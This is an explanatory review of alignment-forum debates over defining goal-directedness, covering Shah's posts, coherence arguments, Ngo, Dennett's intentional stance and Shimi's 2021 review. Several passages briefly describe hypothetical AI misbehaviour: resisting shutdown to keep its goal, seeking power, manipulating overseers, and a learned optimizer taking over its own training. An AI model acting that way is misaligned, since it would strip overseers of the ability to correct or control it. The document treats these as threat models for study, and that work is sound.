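# Reviews of the competing definitions of goal-directedness on AI alignment forums, and whether later work used them

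## What goal-directedness is and why alignment writers wanted a definition

Goal-directedness is the property of pursuing a goal. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, writers have disagreed since at least 2018 about what the property requires. Most of the disagreement took place in posts on two connected websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong's wiki page *Goal-Directedness*, last edited in December 2024, still describes the concept as "in need of formalization".

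Goal-directedness is hard to define even in everyday cases. People readily say that a chess program wants to win, but hardly anyone says that a falling stone wants to land, even though the stone reaches its end state far more reliably. Complexity doesn't explain the difference, since a thunderstorm is more complicated than a chess program and nobody thinks it has a goal. A steady tendency toward one end state doesn't explain it either, because the stone has that tendency.

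Even the claim that chess programs have goals is disputed. In *Chess bots do not have goals* (2026), a LessWrong user called zulupineapple pointed out that a chess program does not react when its opponent makes an illegal move, bait weaker players into mistakes or seek out another game, as one might expect of something trying to win. "Trying to win" predicts the program's choices among legal moves well, but very little beyond them. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, replied that chess programs are safe because their range of outputs is so small, and that their safety is no sign that they lack goals. The two never agreed on what "goal-oriented" meant. The employee admitted to not really understanding zulupineapple's use of the term and was hesitant to offer an alternative.

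### Arguments that rest on the word

The quarrel over chess grew out of *The Problem*, a MIRI essay which argues that artificial superintelligence is very likely to show goal-oriented behavior. The essay gives two reasons. Companies are trying to produce such behavior because it is economically useful, and solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at over 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. The essay uses the word "goal" about 80 times without defining it, by zulupineapple's count.

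The complaint has a logical basis, because a reader who doesn't know which definition of "goal-oriented" is in use can't tell which step of the argument about superintelligence to examine. If a system counts as goal-oriented whenever it moves toward some goal more than away from it, then the premise that a superintelligence will be goal-oriented is trivially true, but, as zulupineapple observed, almost nothing follows about its long-run behavior. Under a more demanding definition, the alarming conclusions may follow, but the premise needs evidence.

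Seven years earlier, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) described what he called the Misspecified Goal argument, which says that a very intelligent AI making long-term plans for a slightly wrong goal will end up working against people. He also wrote that it was not clear how to tell which behavior is goal-directed and which is not.

The same gap affects the proposed remedies, because the same design can be classified differently without changing. If goal-directed systems are dangerous, one response is to build something else. A leading example among Shah's candidates was the approval-directed agent, an AI system that chooses whatever action an overseer would approve of. A commenter on Shah's post asked in what sense doing what another agent likes is not a goal. Shah came to broadly agree and wrote that he would no longer call such a system "not goal-directed",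 though he still thought the distinction important.

### Policies, utilities and stances

Four terms recur in nearly every proposed definition. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation, or after each history of situations. A thermostat's policy might be to switch the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A chess player's might give 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

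*Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is. For an action *a* and possible outcomes *o*,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*).

A move that wins with probability 0.6, draws with probability 0.2 and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. A player who maximizes expected utility prefers it to a guaranteed draw, which has a utility of 0.5.

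Defining a goal-directed system as one that maximizes expected utility is too broad, because it is easy to construct a utility function that fits what a system does. A falling stone, for example, maximizes the function that assigns 1 to its landing exactly where and when it does, and 0 to everything else.

The fourth term, the *intentional stance*, comes from philosophy. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do, and his main example was a chess-playing computer:

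- From the *physical stance* one applies the laws of nature to the thing's actual physical state, as in the prediction that a branch will break when the snows come.
- From the *design stance* one assumes that each part will perform its function, as in "Strike the match and it will light."
- From the intentional stance one ascribes information and goals to the thing and works out what it would be most rational to do. A mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go to the cheese.

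Nobody could in practice predict the computer's next move by tracing energy through its circuits, though it is possible in principle. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent does better to ask what the best move would be, given the rules and the aim of checkmate. This method assumes that the program's design is optimal, so it fails where the design is flawed, but Dennett noted that it worked often enough to be useful. He expected the intentional stance to help wherever the other two stances are impractical and there is reason to assume good design, whether by natural selection or by an engineer.

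The forum explainer *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021) uses a rock sliding down a slope to show where the physical stance is most useful. Gravity and friction already give a precise prediction, so ascribing a wish to the rock would add nothing.

For Dennett, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it, and the choice of stance is pragmatic. The same person can treat a chess computer intentionally as its opponent, from the design stance when reprogramming it, and from the physical stance when repairing it. Dennett declined to say that the computer really has beliefs and desires; his definition requires only that ascribing them helps predict what it does. That is enough for a chess player, but it is awkward for someone who wants to know whether an AI system is dangerous, because the danger presumably does not depend on how well the observer reads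 code.

### Outside and inside

Many later disputes are about whether to judge goal-directedness by a system's behavior or by its internal workings. Under a *behavioral definition*, a system is goal-directed because of what it does or would do. A delivery robot might count as goal-directed because it finds a new route whenever somebody blocks the old one. Under a *structural definition*, which some authors call "mechanistic", the robot qualifies only if it works a certain way inside, for example if its software represents a destination and searches over possible routes.

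Mark Xu (2021), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, offered an analogy from computer science. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. A deterministic automaton has exactly one possible next step at each point, while a nondeterministic automaton may have several. For every nondeterministic automaton there is a deterministic one that accepts the same strings, so you can't tell which kind a machine is even from a complete list of the strings it accepts. If goal-directedness is like nondeterminism, then observing a system's behavior can't settle whether it is goal-directed, but if it is like accepting a certain set of strings, then only behavior matters.

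*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticizes both options, estimating goals from observed behavior and looking for them in a model's internal states. It finds technical and conceptual problems in formalizing goals and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, which suggests that the dependence on an observer in Dennett's account is hard to avoid.

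### Shimi's case for a definition

Adam Shimi's *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020) made the broadest case for working on the concept. Shimi wanted what MIRI calls "deconfusion", which means making a concept clear enough that people can think about it "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", as MIRI's Nate Soares put it. A mathematical formalization would do, but so would a breakdown into simpler informal parts, a list of agreed examples at different levels of goal-directedness, or a list of properties tied to the intuitions behind the idea.

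Shimi went through the alignment research programs he knew and asked what each would gain from a definition of goal-directedness. Some rely on an overseer who monitors an AI during training and needs to know what to look for. One of these, Iterated Distillation and Amplification, splits a hard question into subquestions for separate AI systems, any of which might try to manipulate the final answer. Shimi reasoned that manipulation probably takes long-term planning toward some end, so a check for goal-directedness would partly serve as a check for manipulation. He also considered *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about trained models that themselves search for ways to meet an internal objective. Critics doubted that real models would represent an objective explicitly. A definition of goal-directedness would let researchers ask whether the paper's warnings hold without that assumption.

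A second group of programs uses utility functions or reward functions to represent goals and values. Shimi objected that every system maximizes some utility function, even systems like the stone that nobody would call goal-directed. Researchers at DeepMind were using causal graphs to work out which variables an agent has an incentive to observe or control, with the agent's goal represented as a utility node. If a theory of goals ruled out most utility functions, their results would describe actual goal-directed systems more closely. Shimi expected a similar gain for value learning, the attempt to have an AI learn what people care about, and for measures of an AI's impact on the world.

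Shimi's remaining reasons, about mathematical foundations, are the weakest. One was that Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic research would need a way to capture levels of goal-directedness, but he granted that she already had a definition that might be enough for her purposes. Another concerned agents that are part of the world they model. He wrote that such an agent cannot contain an exact model of that world, because the model would have to contain itself without end. Vladimir Nesov objected in the comments that quines, programs that print their own source code, are an intuitive counterexample. Shimi answered that he was no expert and had only been reporting what specialists wrote. The mistake does not undermine the case for a definition, which rests on the trouble with utility functions and not on the impossibility of exact models.

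### The forums and the main texts

That exchange is typical of criticism on these sites, which have no referees. An author publishes a post, readers vote and comment on it under their names or pseudonyms, and the author may then revise it, as Shah did when a commenter suggested that his 2018 post link to *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The Alignment Newsletter, which Shah edited, summarized new work with short opinions, and some readers knew a post only from its summary there. Authors do not have to cite earlier posts on the same subject.

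The sites list, under each post, later posts and comments that link to it. The list for *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* has 38 entries, dated from December 2018 to February 2026. Seven are comments, five are issues of the newsletter, and four posts appear twice because they were also published on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Alignment Forum lists two links to *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*. These counts are weak evidence that later work used a post, since an author can link to it without building on it.

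Shah's four posts appeared in *Value Learning*, a series on whether one could make AI safe by giving it the correct utility function. Shimi's group took up goal-directedness in 2020. The dates below come from LessWrong, except the date of the November 2020 post, which comes from the Alignment Forum.

| Date | Author | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Dec 2018 | Shah | *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* |
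| 3 Dec 2018 | Shah | *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (earlier title: "do not imply") |
| 5 Jan 2019 | Shah | *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* |
| 7 Jan 2019 | Shah | *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* |
| 20 Feb 2020 | Shimi | *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* |
| 3 Jun 2020 | Shimi | *Focus: you are allowed to be bad at accomplishing your goals* |
| 8 Jun 2020 | Shimi | *Goal-directedness is behavioral, not structural* |
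| 22 Jun 2020 | Shimi | *Locality of goals* |
| 2 Jul 2020 | Campolo | *Goals and short descriptions* |
| 16 Aug 2020 | Shimi | *Goal-Directedness: What Success Looks Like* |
| 9 Nov 2020 | Shimi | *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* |
| 18 Jan 2021 | Shimi, Campolo and Collman | *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* |
| 19 Jan 2021 | Shimi | *Against the Backward Approach to Goal-Directedness* |
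| 11 Mar 2021 | Shimi | *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* |
| 8 Aug 2021 | Shimi | *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* |
| 9 Aug 2021 | Shimi | *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* |
| 13 Aug 2021 | Shimi | *A review of "Agents and Devices"* |

The six posts from February to August 2020 form a series that Shimi (2020) described in *Toying With Goal-Directedness* as "not fully polished". The posts presented their writers' own ideas, and the group (Shimi, Michele Campolo, Joe Collman and Sabrina Tang) did not claim to agree on them. The group produced the January 2021 review together. It drew five tests for a definition from existing writing and applied them to four proposed definitions. Shimi alone wrote the 2021 follow-ups.

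The first question about these reviews is whether they reconciled the competing definitions, or at least gave people a way to choose among them. One early sign is discouraging. Nearly seven months after the joint review, Shimi (2021) wrote in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* that he did not know whether a goal-directed system would show a given behavior. The second question is whether later authors used the reviews when they wrote their own definitions. Xu published his mechanistic account seven weeks after the joint review, and dozens of posts on the topic have followed.

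## Rohin Shah's 2018–19 posts and the intuitions they collected

Shah began from the Misspecified Goal argument, according to which a very intelligent AI with a slightly wrong goal will end up working against people. He tried to clarify the argument's central term rather than refute the argument. In the comments under *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, he wrote that he agreed with the argument if the AI has goals. He doubted that this could be assumed.

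A commenter asked whose argument it was. Shah had looked briefly for a citation and found none, but he often met people who seemed to believe it. In the version the commenter preferred, some people build goal-directed AI because it helps them get what they want, others build their own to compete, and the outcome may be catastrophic if nobody knows how to specify the goals correctly. This version doesn't treat goals as a by-product of intelligence. Shah thought it was a good argument and dealt with it in a separate post.

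One natural definition is that a goal-directed system searches over its possible actions and picks the one that scores best on some measure of goodness. Shah rejected this as neither necessary nor sufficient, and collected intuitions instead. Many humans are goal-directed, even though there is no goal built into the brain that they use to choose actions. And a program could search for actions whose names begin with the letter "A", but hardly anyone would say it was pursuing a goal. Shah had first called the search sufficient, but changed the sentence after a reader objected.

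### Two ways to play TicTacToe

Shah's main intuition concerns how a system behaves in new situations. He imagined two programs that play TicTacToe. One takes the position and the rules as input and runs minimax, an algorithm that follows every line of play to the end of the game and picks the move with the best result, assuming both sides play their best moves. The other looks up its moves in a table. If the table lists the move minimax would choose for every position, the two programs play identically, but intuitively only the minimax program is trying to win.

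Now suppose that the win condition changes, so that three in a row loses. Take this position, with O to move:

```
O O .
X X O
. X X
```

O can play in the top right corner or the bottom left. Under the usual rules, the top right completes a row and wins (+1), while the bottom left leads to a draw (0) because X then fills the last square without completing a line. Both programs play top right. Under the reversed rules, the top right scores −1 and the bottom left still scores 0. The minimax program computes the new values and plays bottom left for the draw. The other program's table still lists the top right, so it completes its row and loses.

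Shah argued that when people say a system is pursuing a goal, they mean to predict how it will act in new circumstances. He therefore suggested that a system is goal-directed if one can predict its behavior in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some particular goal. The Misspecified Goal argument relies on such predictions. For example, researchers worry that an AI would stop people from turning it off because it could not achieve its goal afterwards, and the AI may well never have encountered an attempt to turn it off before.

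In this example, the minimax program receives the rules as input, but the table does not. A larger table, with a second set of entries for the reversed game, would also pass the test, failing only when somebody invented another variant. The result therefore depends on which circumstances count as new, and Shah did not say how wide a range to consider.

A commenter had a different worry, that making the table might itself have involved goal-directed behavior. Shah agreed that some goal or specification picks out the desired behavior from all the possible ones, but replied that this goal need not be inside the AI system or be long-term.

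Shah also remarked in December 2018 that AI systems of the time were particularly bad at generalizing to new situations. His remark is not evidence of how current systems behave.

### Power and ignorance

A system that optimizes for some goal over the long term would probably seek more power and resources and try to improve its own algorithms. Shah treated this as a consequence of goal-directedness, not its definition, because power helps with a wide variety of goals. Power-seeking still matters to the Misspecified Goal argument, since an AI would probably have to accumulate power before it could cause a catastrophe. Shah found the idea of power-seeking most useful for thinking about trained models that run an optimization process of their own. Such a model is unlikely to do major harm unless it can take over the process that trains it, which seems a lot like gaining power.

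The remaining, more cynical intuition is that people may ascribe goals to a system when they don't understand how it works, and stop once they do. Before anyone understood natural selection, people inferred a designer from the complexity of living things. Biologists can now predict the timescales of evolutionary change, which nobody could do just by assuming that evolution optimizes reproductive fitness. Shah's example from AI was OpenAI Five, a program that learned a video game by playing against itself. Someone who knows how it learned can predict that it has never seen certain tactics, such as standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly. Nobody could predict this just by assuming that it is trying to win.

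Dennett was content for the intentional stance to depend on what the observer finds practical, but Shah saw this dependence as a possible flaw in the case for AI risk. If "it has a goal" means only that we have no better model of the system, then the Misspecified Goal argument extends a model adopted out of ignorance to extreme scenarios, where we should be much more uncertain. Shah didn't think anyone would endorse the argument in that form, but he suspected that some of its appeal came from this reasoning. The argument is much stronger if the goal predicts the system's behavior in new situations very precisely, because we then know something about the system itself.

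### Why utility maximization excludes nothing

Two days later Shah turned to the most obvious formal definition, that a goal-directed system is one that maximizes expected utility. Many alignment writers believed, because of *coherence arguments*, that sufficiently intelligent systems would do this. These arguments show that an agent with inconsistent preferences can end up worse off by its own standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI gave the example of a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up back at the start with $150 less.

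The usual formal version is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and it has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
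- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. A superintelligence would presumably fix any exploitable inconsistency that humans could notice, so it should look to us like an expected utility maximizer. Many people think such maximizers are dangerous.

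Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepted that a superintelligence would look like an expected utility maximizer and denied that this tells us anything. Take any policy π whatever, and define a utility function over histories *h* and actions *a*:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if π takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Over 100 steps, a system that always follows π collects 100 points, while one that departs from it at any step collects at most 99. So π maximizes U. Because π could be any policy, every possible system maximizes some utility function of this kind, and the falling stone's is one example.

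In the comments, someone who had co-written an earlier paper with the same idea pointed out that the construction needs one fix. Suppose that in a 100-step run, following π leads to a shutdown after step 3. A system that follows π collects 3 points, but one that avoids the shutdown by disobeying π at step 3 could obey it for the other 97 steps and collect 99. The fix is to give a system no more points once it departs from π. Shah replied that he had been assuming an infinite run, where either version works.

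The theorem does not rule out utility functions like U because most of its axioms concern probabilities. In a deterministic world, transitivity is the only axiom that constrains much, and an observer can always satisfy it by ranking the history a system brings about above the others. Shah thought the theorem useful to someone who already has preferences over outcomes and uncertain beliefs about the world, since it describes how to act on them. It is not evidence that a given system has preferences at all.

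Shah gave three examples of systems that maximize a utility function but did not seem goal-directed to him: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with "A", and an agent with a randomly generated policy. Nobody can exploit the twitching robot with bad trades, because it hardly seems to have preferences.

Shah answered the objection that none of these systems is intelligent by describing an agent that could, in principle, predict the world very accurately and know how to bring about different outcomes, without any of this knowledge affecting its actions. He agreed that no one would build such an agent, but said this was a fact about the people who build AI systems and didn't follow from intelligence alone.

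Shah also argued that a slightly wrong utility function need not lead to catastrophe. If a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to all others, an error might be giving 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The familiar worry concerns errors about high-level concepts, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, and utility functions built on such concepts are a small and special class. He did expect a system with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be relatively simple.

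The mathematics is sound, but how much it refutes is disputed. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah's conclusion. Yudkowsky himself objected much later, in a comment under Shah's post, that training an AI on later outcomes would eliminate strategies that run in circles, and with them any strange preference for histories full of circular trades. Another commenter replied that this is a good reason to expect an AI to care about outcomes, but that it is a separate premise about training, and Shah had only claimed that such a premise is needed. That reply seems right, because Shah's argument only rules out inferring goals from intelligence alone.

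### Ngo on travel in circles

The obvious way to save the coherence argument is to forbid utility functions over whole histories. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Richard Ngo, 2019) examined the consequences of doing so. Ngo first noted that the axioms apply to hypothetical preferences at a single moment, whereas Yudkowsky's claim was about observed behavior over time. Connecting the two requires deciding what an outcome is.

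If an outcome is a *world-trajectory*, the entire course of the universe, then no behavior is incoherent. The traveler who pays $150 to return to San Francisco may assign more utility to trajectories that include a round trip. Yudkowsky used this case as an example of incoherence, so Ngo concluded that Yudkowsky must have meant something else by "outcome".

The alternative is that an outcome is a *world-state*, a snapshot of the universe at one instant. Each state *s* then has a fixed value *u*(*s*), and a coherent agent always takes the action that leads to the best expected future:

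V(*s*) = *u*(*s*) + max over *a* of Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · V(*s′*).

Here V(*s*) is the value of being in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on, and *s′* is a possible next state. The agent ignores the past except as evidence about the present and the future. If only the traveler's current city matters, and staying put was an option, the round trip is now a mistake.

But Ngo pointed out that no coherence theorem requires utility to depend on world-states, and that the requirement would exclude reasonable goals. For example, someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. There may be no single snapshot of the world that shows whether they succeeded, because the records for some earlier year may be missing or false. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song and would not be satisfied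 with playing the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest. Ngo thought that almost everyone cares about trajectories to some extent, since most people follow rules or try to be virtuous as well as weighing outcomes.

The definition has another problem even for someone willing to give up those goals. The traveler never returns to quite the same state, because by the end of the trip they are slightly older and remember the journey. If a utility function can depend on those differences, the circular trip again doesn't prove that the traveler is incoherent. People ordinarily ignore such details. If somebody refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though they now remember refusing. To call the traveler incoherent, we have to assume that the agent sorts outcomes by the features humans find important, and the theorems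 don't include that assumption.

Ngo proposed giving up formal coherence as a way to predict real behavior and using Shah's notion of goal-directedness instead, which he thought "more upfront about being inherently subjective". He later added a note that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the broad thrust of the post. The objection about the book does not depend on those definitions, because it assumes only that some sensible goals concern what happens over time.

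### Reasons to build goal-directed systems, and alternatives

Even if intelligence doesn't guarantee goals, people might still build systems that have them. Shah's post of 5 January 2019 considered why. The strongest reasons are economic. People want help with their goals, and goal-directed systems can find strategies that no human would have thought of, as the Go program AlphaGo did with move 37. Shah accepted both points but thought they might leave room for other designs. For instance, a person could decide each day what an AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day, though Shah did not claim this would be safe.

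Shah also thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward, was a likely source of goal-directed systems. In theory such a system is meant to find the actions with the highest total reward, but he wrote that the systems of that time mostly repeated what had worked before and optimized only within a single episode of training. Training a chief executive this way would therefore require running many complete careers. He later came to think the approach was more likely to produce very general AI, and became more inclined to expect powerful systems to be goal-directed.

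Shah gave less weight to the observation that humans, the one clear example of general intelligence, seem to be goal-directed. That is close to a sample of one, and evolution is an unusually blind search process. He also said he was baffled by the suggestion that goals make a system easier to predict. We can predict that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game without predicting his moves, but if a goal-directed AI tends toward catastrophe, the outcome we can predict more easily is the catastrophe.

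Overall Shah expected goal-directed systems by default. Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, therefore listed some designs that might avoid the problem:

- An AI that takes instructions in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense, so that it doesn't stop people from giving it a new instruction in the middle of a task.
- A *corrigible* AI, roughly one that lets people correct it. Shah left the explanation to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.
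- *Comprehensive AI Services*, a proposal by Eric Drexler in which many limited systems work together. One service might produce a plan within an hour, and another might carry out the next step of it.

Shah admitted that one could redescribe each of these as pursuing a single goal. For example, the AI with common sense could have the goal of following orders without doing anything that people would reliably judge to be crazy. He didn't want that version, because it raises the old question of what happens if the goal is slightly wrong. He hoped instead for systems whose good behavior was inherent in how they reason. He did not know how to build them, and claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule them out.

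Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on these sites, was about equally pessimistic about AI with goals and AI without them. He wrote that goal-directed agents are economically efficient and have a body of theory behind them, and that competition might push the alternatives toward the same behavior. Shah was more hopeful because he thought an adequate informal solution would very likely be good enough. But he strongly agreed with Dai that it is confusing to think about corrigible agents in relation to goal-directed ones, and he called this the biggest downside of trying to build systems without goals.

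Another exchange shows that the same reasoning system can produce goal-directed behavior or not, depending on how someone uses it. Adrià Garriga-Alonso proposed logic-based reasoning systems, which only try to prove or disprove statements, as the standard example of AI without goals. Shah agreed, but added that if someone asks such a system which action would maximize some function and then performs that action, the resulting behavior is goal-directed.

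### Goals that belong to someone else

The approval-directed agent, which does whatever its overseer would approve of, was the hardest case. The commenter who asked why "do what this other agent likes" is not a goal objected more generally to ad hoc exceptions. Excluding this agent would mean defining a goal as anything except doing what someone likes, then adding further exceptions for doing what is good for someone or what someone will reward. The commenter accepted an exception for the agent that chooses actions starting with "A", because a definition can exclude all criteria that depend on what actions are called rather than what they do. No similar principle seemed to exclude approval.

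Shah explained why he wanted the exception in the discussion under his January post. He imagined an assistant that pursues some goal X because he does. If he switches to goal Y, a well-aligned assistant switches too, because it was only ever directed at whatever he wanted. Unlike an AI that cared about X for its own sake, it has no reason to resist the change. In the same discussion, he conceded that "goal-directed" might be the wrong word for the property he cared about, which was closer to pursuing subgoals, such as survival and resources, that help with almost any goal.

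His later concession to the commenter appears only in the comments on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. A note in the main text still gives his earlier view, that a system whose goal-directed behavior comes from looking at another agent is not itself goal-directed.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, illustrated the remaining difference by comparing an AI that studies a woman in order to help her achieve her goals with an AI that studies a racecar in order to make it go faster. The two tasks seemed fundamentally similar to him, but the AI helping the woman didn't seem to acquire dangerous subgoals. Shah basically agreed. He replied that a system with a known, definite utility function is clearly goal-directed and a system that maximizes no simple utility function is not, but that it is unclear whether a system that learns its utility function from people is goal-directed.

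The largest gap in the posts is that Shah did not specify what "simple" means in that answer. He wanted "human well-being" to count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" not to count, but wrote that he did not know how to distinguish such cases in theory. His test of generalization depends on the distinction. If any goal is allowed, the TicTacToe table has the goal of playing the moves it lists, and that goal predicts its behavior perfectly even after the rules change. Shah noticed this and suggested that such a goal is too weird and complicated to count, but he gave no measure of complexity or threshold. He put quotation marks around "definition" when he referred to his own account. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), a user called Ronny thought Shah's case against the coherence argument was technically sound, but observed that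 Shah had not formally defined goal-directed behavior and relied on readers' intuitions about it.

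## How the 2021 review drew five tests from the literature

In their January 2021 review, Shimi, Campolo and Collman credited Shah's posts as the first widely read public work they knew of to question whether AI systems must have goals. They started from the gap those posts had left, because they thought "fuzzy intuitions" were not enough for deciding whether to pursue less goal-directed designs.

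The review still gave weight to intuitions, adopting Vanessa Kosoy's suggestion that they do for philosophy what experimental data do for science. In its view, a definition should mostly agree with intuitions in the simple and obvious cases. If it contradicts one intuition, it needs a solid foundation in most of the others.

### From reading to tests

The authors read forum posts, papers and books that discuss goals, and picked out five topics that came up repeatedly. For each topic they described what their sources had written, then stated a condition that a definition should meet. They called these conditions tests and meant to use them to "falsify" proposed definitions. In shortened form, the tests are:

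1. *What goals are.* The possible goals cannot simply be all utility functions.
2. *Explainability.* A definition should come with a way to explain systems by their goals. The more goal-directed a system is, the more this explanation should outdo purely mechanistic ones at prediction.
3. *Generalization.* The more goal-directed a system is, the better it should adapt to changes in its environment.
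4. *Far-sightedness.* The more goal-directed a system is, the longer the timescale of its goals should be.
5. *Competence.* A system needs only a minimal ability to accomplish its goal, but the more goal-directed it is, the more efficiently it should do so.

All the tests but the first treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The authors assumed only that it has different levels and that some pairs of systems may not be comparable.

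Many of the review's sources came from AI alignment, including the posts by Shah and Ngo, *Risks from Learned Optimization* and Drexler's work on Comprehensive AI Services. Its sources from outside the field included Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*, a survey of neuroscience research on habits, and machine learning papers about inferring goals from behavior.

The review describes no search method, such as databases, search terms or a date range, and gives no rule for including or excluding sources. One source came from a reader's comment. In June 2020 a user called xuan commented on Shimi's *Focus* (2020), a post about systems that are bad at achieving their goals, and described a paper xuan had co-written on inferring the goals of agents with limited planning ability. Shimi replied that his group was reading for a literature review and had added the paper to its list. The review cites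 the paper under three of the five topics.

It is fine to find a good paper that way, but a reader can't tell how typical the sources are or repeat the search. This matters most where the authors reported finding no disagreement, since nobody else knows where they looked.

The review omits at least one large body of work, on the "cybernetic" theory of goals. According to Matthew Tugby, a philosopher at Durham University, this theory became popular in the twentieth century, has behaviorist roots and explains goal-directedness as a property of whole systems. He says the theory is hard to state in terms of what a system would do in other circumstances without running into counterexamples, circularity or triviality. This debate was relevant to the review because Shah's proposed test of behavior in new circumstances has much the same form. A commenter recommended work in cybernetics to the review's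 authors after they published it.

The authors came closer to stating a rule for choosing tests than for choosing sources. They considered self-awareness, one of Ngo's criteria for goal-directedness, but left it out because it was "far from a consensus in the literature". By that standard they should probably have left out the fourth test, far-sightedness, too, since they found it required almost only in alignment writing.

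Evan Hubinger, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah, Robert Miles, Daniel Kokotajlo and Vanessa Kosoy commented on drafts. Four of them had written work that the review discusses, and Ngo and Kosoy had each proposed one of the four definitions that it scores. Their comments presumably made misreadings of the alignment sources less likely. All six were from the AI safety community, so the drafts had no comparable check on the neuroscience.

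The authors wrote that they did not necessarily share the intuitions behind the tests and were only extracting them from the literature. When Shah summarized the review for the Alignment Newsletter as identifying five properties that "should be true" of a goal-directed system, Shimi objected that the authors had not claimed this. They had articulated the properties to "force" anyone who defines goal-directedness to discuss them. Shah changed the sentence in response. In another comment, Shimi added that a good definition need not include all the intuitions, though it probably needs to address them.

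That is a much weaker role than falsification. If a definition fails a test that is only meant to start a discussion, its author can explain why the intuition is mistaken and keep the definition. But the tests repeatedly use the word "should", so Shah's first summary was a natural reading of them.

### Which utility functions count as goals

The first test has the firmest support because it rests on Shah's proof that any behavior maximizes some utility function. The authors read the top comments under his post to see whether he had convinced alignment researchers, and concluded that he apparently had. The only pushback they found, such as a post by Wei Dai and a review by Kosoy, concerned the coherence arguments or Shah's conclusions. They found nobody who defended the set of all utility functions as an account of goals. Top comments are a poor sample of a field, but the argument is a short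 proof and doesn't depend on how many people accepted it.

The sources agree much less about what to use instead. Some keep utility functions but restrict them. Shah expected simple functions to lead to goal-directed behavior, and Ronny asked whether maximizing a utility function is the simplest explanation of what a system does. A function that lists every action a system takes is probably as complicated as a mechanical description of the system, so on Ronny's view it explains nothing.

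The 2021 review added a point from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which argues that a preference for simple models during training favors models that run their own optimization process. This support is weaker than it looks, because the argument concerns the simplicity of the whole model, and a simple model could in principle pursue a complicated goal, for instance by reading the goal from its surroundings.

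The forum user Hoagy proposed a different restriction, that an agent's available actions must systematically change its expected utility. If a utility function gives 1 to every possible outcome, an agent with that function already has the maximum and has no reason to choose one action over another. Hoagy's condition excludes such cases and fits the intuition that a goal-directed system works to bring something about.

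Ngo suggested giving up utility functions over states of the world. He thought an agent's goals could be formulated in whatever concepts the agent has, whether these refer to its own thoughts, moral rules or outcomes in the world. The reviewers liked the idea but admitted that nobody knows how to find such concepts in a trained system, or even how to define "concept".

As evidence that concept-based goals are workable, they cited xuan's paper, which expresses goals in a language for specifying planning problems. A goal in such a language might be that one block is on top of another. According to the abstract, which xuan posted under *Focus*, the method infers goals more accurately than earlier methods that infer a reward function from behavior. However, the researchers supplied a small set of possible goals in advance. The experiment shows that goals in this format can be useful to an observer,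 but it does not show whether anyone could read a system's own concepts out of the system.

Taken literally, the test is very easy to pass. A definition that allowed every utility function except one would pass, though it would be no more informative than one that allowed them all. The test also does not require a definition to exclude Shah's example of picking actions by their first letter. The authors reported a consensus only about what goals are not.

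### Prediction from goals

The second test starts from the fact that knowing a player's goal helps you predict and explain its behavior. If you know that the Go program AlphaGo is trying to win, you can't predict its next move, but you can predict that it will probably win and that it won't play terrible moves. Knowing that AlphaGo's human opponent wants to win also helps explain the opponent's moves, even if the opponent will almost certainly lose.

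The main source is Dennett, who held that the intentional stance is worth taking when it improves prediction. He also argued that the things that truly have beliefs are exactly those this stance predicts well. The review extended his claim to goals, so that a system is goal-directed exactly when the stance predicts it well, whatever happens inside it.

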